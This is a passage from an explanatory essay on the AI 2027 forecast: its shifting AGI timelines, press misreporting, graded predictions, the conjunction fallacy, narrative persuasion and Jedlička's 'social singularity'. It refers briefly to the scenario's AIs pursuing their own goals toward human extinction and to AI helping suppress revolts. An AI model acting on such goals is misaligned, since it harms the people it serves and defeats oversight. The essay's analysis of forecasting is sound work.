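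When the authors began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but they kept the story's dates. Lifland told Filan that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. A story is harder to update than a probability because its elections, thefts and new models all depend on one another's dates.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 47% over later years and never. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 28%, and the median falls in 2029.

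The authors added a note about this to the scenario's foreword in November 2025. They had stressed their uncertainty several times in the original text, but they had also called the pace of progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess", and readers could easily think this applied to the date as well.

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. One headline read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the reports compared the old forecast's mode with new medians, and that some implied the authors had been confident of 2027. Journalists had also attributed results from the group's new model to Kokotajlo, although the results used Lifland's settings and the website labelled them as Lifland's. The group wrote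 to each publication, and the only one to reply denied any mistake.

Their actual medians for AGI had moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

A reader who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's 2035 would see an eight-year delay, but neither man's median had moved by more than four years.

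The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a somewhat lower milestone than the superhuman coder, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, which they interpreted as showing that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By that measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%.

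Because the scenario included so many figures, its authors could also compare its 2025 predictions with what happened (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, overall, measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%.

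The grades still depended on some choices. The 65% came from averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Even so, these grades were less open to dispute than their judgment that it was fairly accurate to say AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025.

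### Does detail make a story less likely?

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high, but the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman published the experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives the two countries a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine.

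The same mistake may lie behind the inconsistent estimates of extinction in Grace and colleagues' survey.

A detailed scenario gives readers many chances to make it. Suppose that a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the probability of the whole story is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A reader could find every step convincing and fail to notice that the story as a whole will probably not happen. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps, and some were unlikely even on their own. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10–20% chance to the particular goals the AIs have in the story.

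Kokotajlo agreed with Jasmine Sun, who interviewed him for jasmi.news, that the probability of exactly this story was "extremely small". He expects what happens to broadly resemble the story, which he regards as one branch of a tree of possible futures. A story's ending is at least as likely as the whole story, and can be more likely, because other stories can end the same way.

The steps may also be correlated. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of the five steps has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 44%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed such a positive correlation between the obstacles on the way to a superhuman coder. But if each 80% already means "given that the earlier steps happened", the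 correlation is included and 33% is the right answer.

Lifland also explained why a scenario should not simply follow the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens. A three-year scenario written by this rule would contain no surprises, although the chance of at least one is about two in three. To be typical, a scenario therefore has to include some unlikely events, and critics can then attack any of them as unlikely. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

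Describing the future as a branching tree would help readers more if they could read more of the branches. The authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Kokotajlo said that only about 15 people entered and that most of the entries were poor. Most readers therefore had only one story with two endings to represent all the possibilities.

### Why stories are hard to rebut

In *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (2021), Raymond Mar and colleagues combined results from more than 33,000 people and found that they understood and remembered stories better than essays. This supports writing *AI 2027* as a story, but does not show which parts of a story readers remember. The press coverage suggests that its readers remembered the year and the extinction, but not the 80% ranges.

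*Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) explains why stories persuade. A scientific argument makes a general claim and has to justify it, so an opponent can look for weak evidence or a counterexample. A story describes what happened in one case, and the events seem to demonstrate the point. If someone says that smoking is harmless because their grandmother smoked until she was 95, statistics on lung cancer do not show that the story is false.

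A scenario is even harder to contradict, because its events are in the future. If a security expert showed that spies could not steal OpenBrain's model as described, the authors could change the method of theft, or leave it out, and keep the ending. Their supplements partly solve this problem, since a critic can dispute a stated assumption and recalculate the date. The blogger titotal did this in 2025, and Lifland says the group changed its model in response to some of the criticisms.

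Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker, in *Strategic Storytelling* (2020), found that weak facts were more persuasive inside a story than alone, but that putting strong facts into a story could make them less persuasive. They attribute this to the story drawing attention away from the facts. They studied short messages, such as advertisements. If the result also holds for long forecasts, a forecaster with good evidence should present it separately from the story, and readers should be most careful when the evidence appears only inside a story.

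### Jedlička's missing people

A scenario can also change the events it describes. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety, although he expects they would find other excuses without it. A published forecast could also encourage a slowdown. The November 2026 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same post urges the industry to pause. If enough people take that advice, the assumption will no longer hold and the forecast can't be tested.

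Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many scenarios ignore such reactions. He concentrates on two about gradual decline. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's, smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and politics. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both describe how harms reinforce one another but not how people might hold them back. He lists several things that could change the course of events:

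- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money.
- Workers and others who lose out organise against AI, and those who depend on it organise in its defence.
- Early decisions become hard to reverse, as they did with the width of railway tracks.
- Countries adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ.
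- Some people become attached to AI companions, while others resent machines that limit their freedom.

He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality because it includes the rivalry between the United States and China. It also includes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington and congressional subpoenas for OpenBrain's staff.

The criticism is partly fair, because a scenario in which nobody resists effectively rests on an assumption about resistance, even if its author never mentions it. But Jedlička's historical examples mainly show that people resist new technology, not that they succeed. He concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and of later machine-breakers was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a revolt to fail: governments would have AI to help suppress it. Adding a social conflict to a story may make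 it sound more plausible, but doesn't make it more probable. Writing several branches, as Jedlička advises, avoids this mistake only if the writer also says how likely each branch is.

His remedy is another loaded term, "social singularity", which he defines as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". He distinguishes it from a technological singularity because either could happen without the other, and the social one could come first and prevent the technological one. Scenarios often leave out this useful distinction.

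However, Jedlička does not define "social singularity" well enough for a forecast. He calls it a process in one sentence, and in another the point at which reactions to AI become powerful enough to redirect its "development, deployment, or governance". Elsewhere he includes reactions to AI that has already arrived. He gives no measure of how large the redirection must be. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 because they expected AGI, and the company then changed the direction of the field. On one reading, the social singularity therefore began more than ten years ago, while on another it would take a revolution. Jedlička leaves later research to specify when his mechanisms become decisive.

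Stated without its name, the idea is that people may react so strongly to the AI they expect that they change which AI gets built. A forecaster could test it by asking whether, before 2030, a government will stop its leading AI company from training new models for at least six months because it fears what future models could do. This question leaves out strikes, boycotts and much else that Jedlička has in mind, but a scenario writer could give the event a date and a probability, then work out what the company's rivals would do during those six months.
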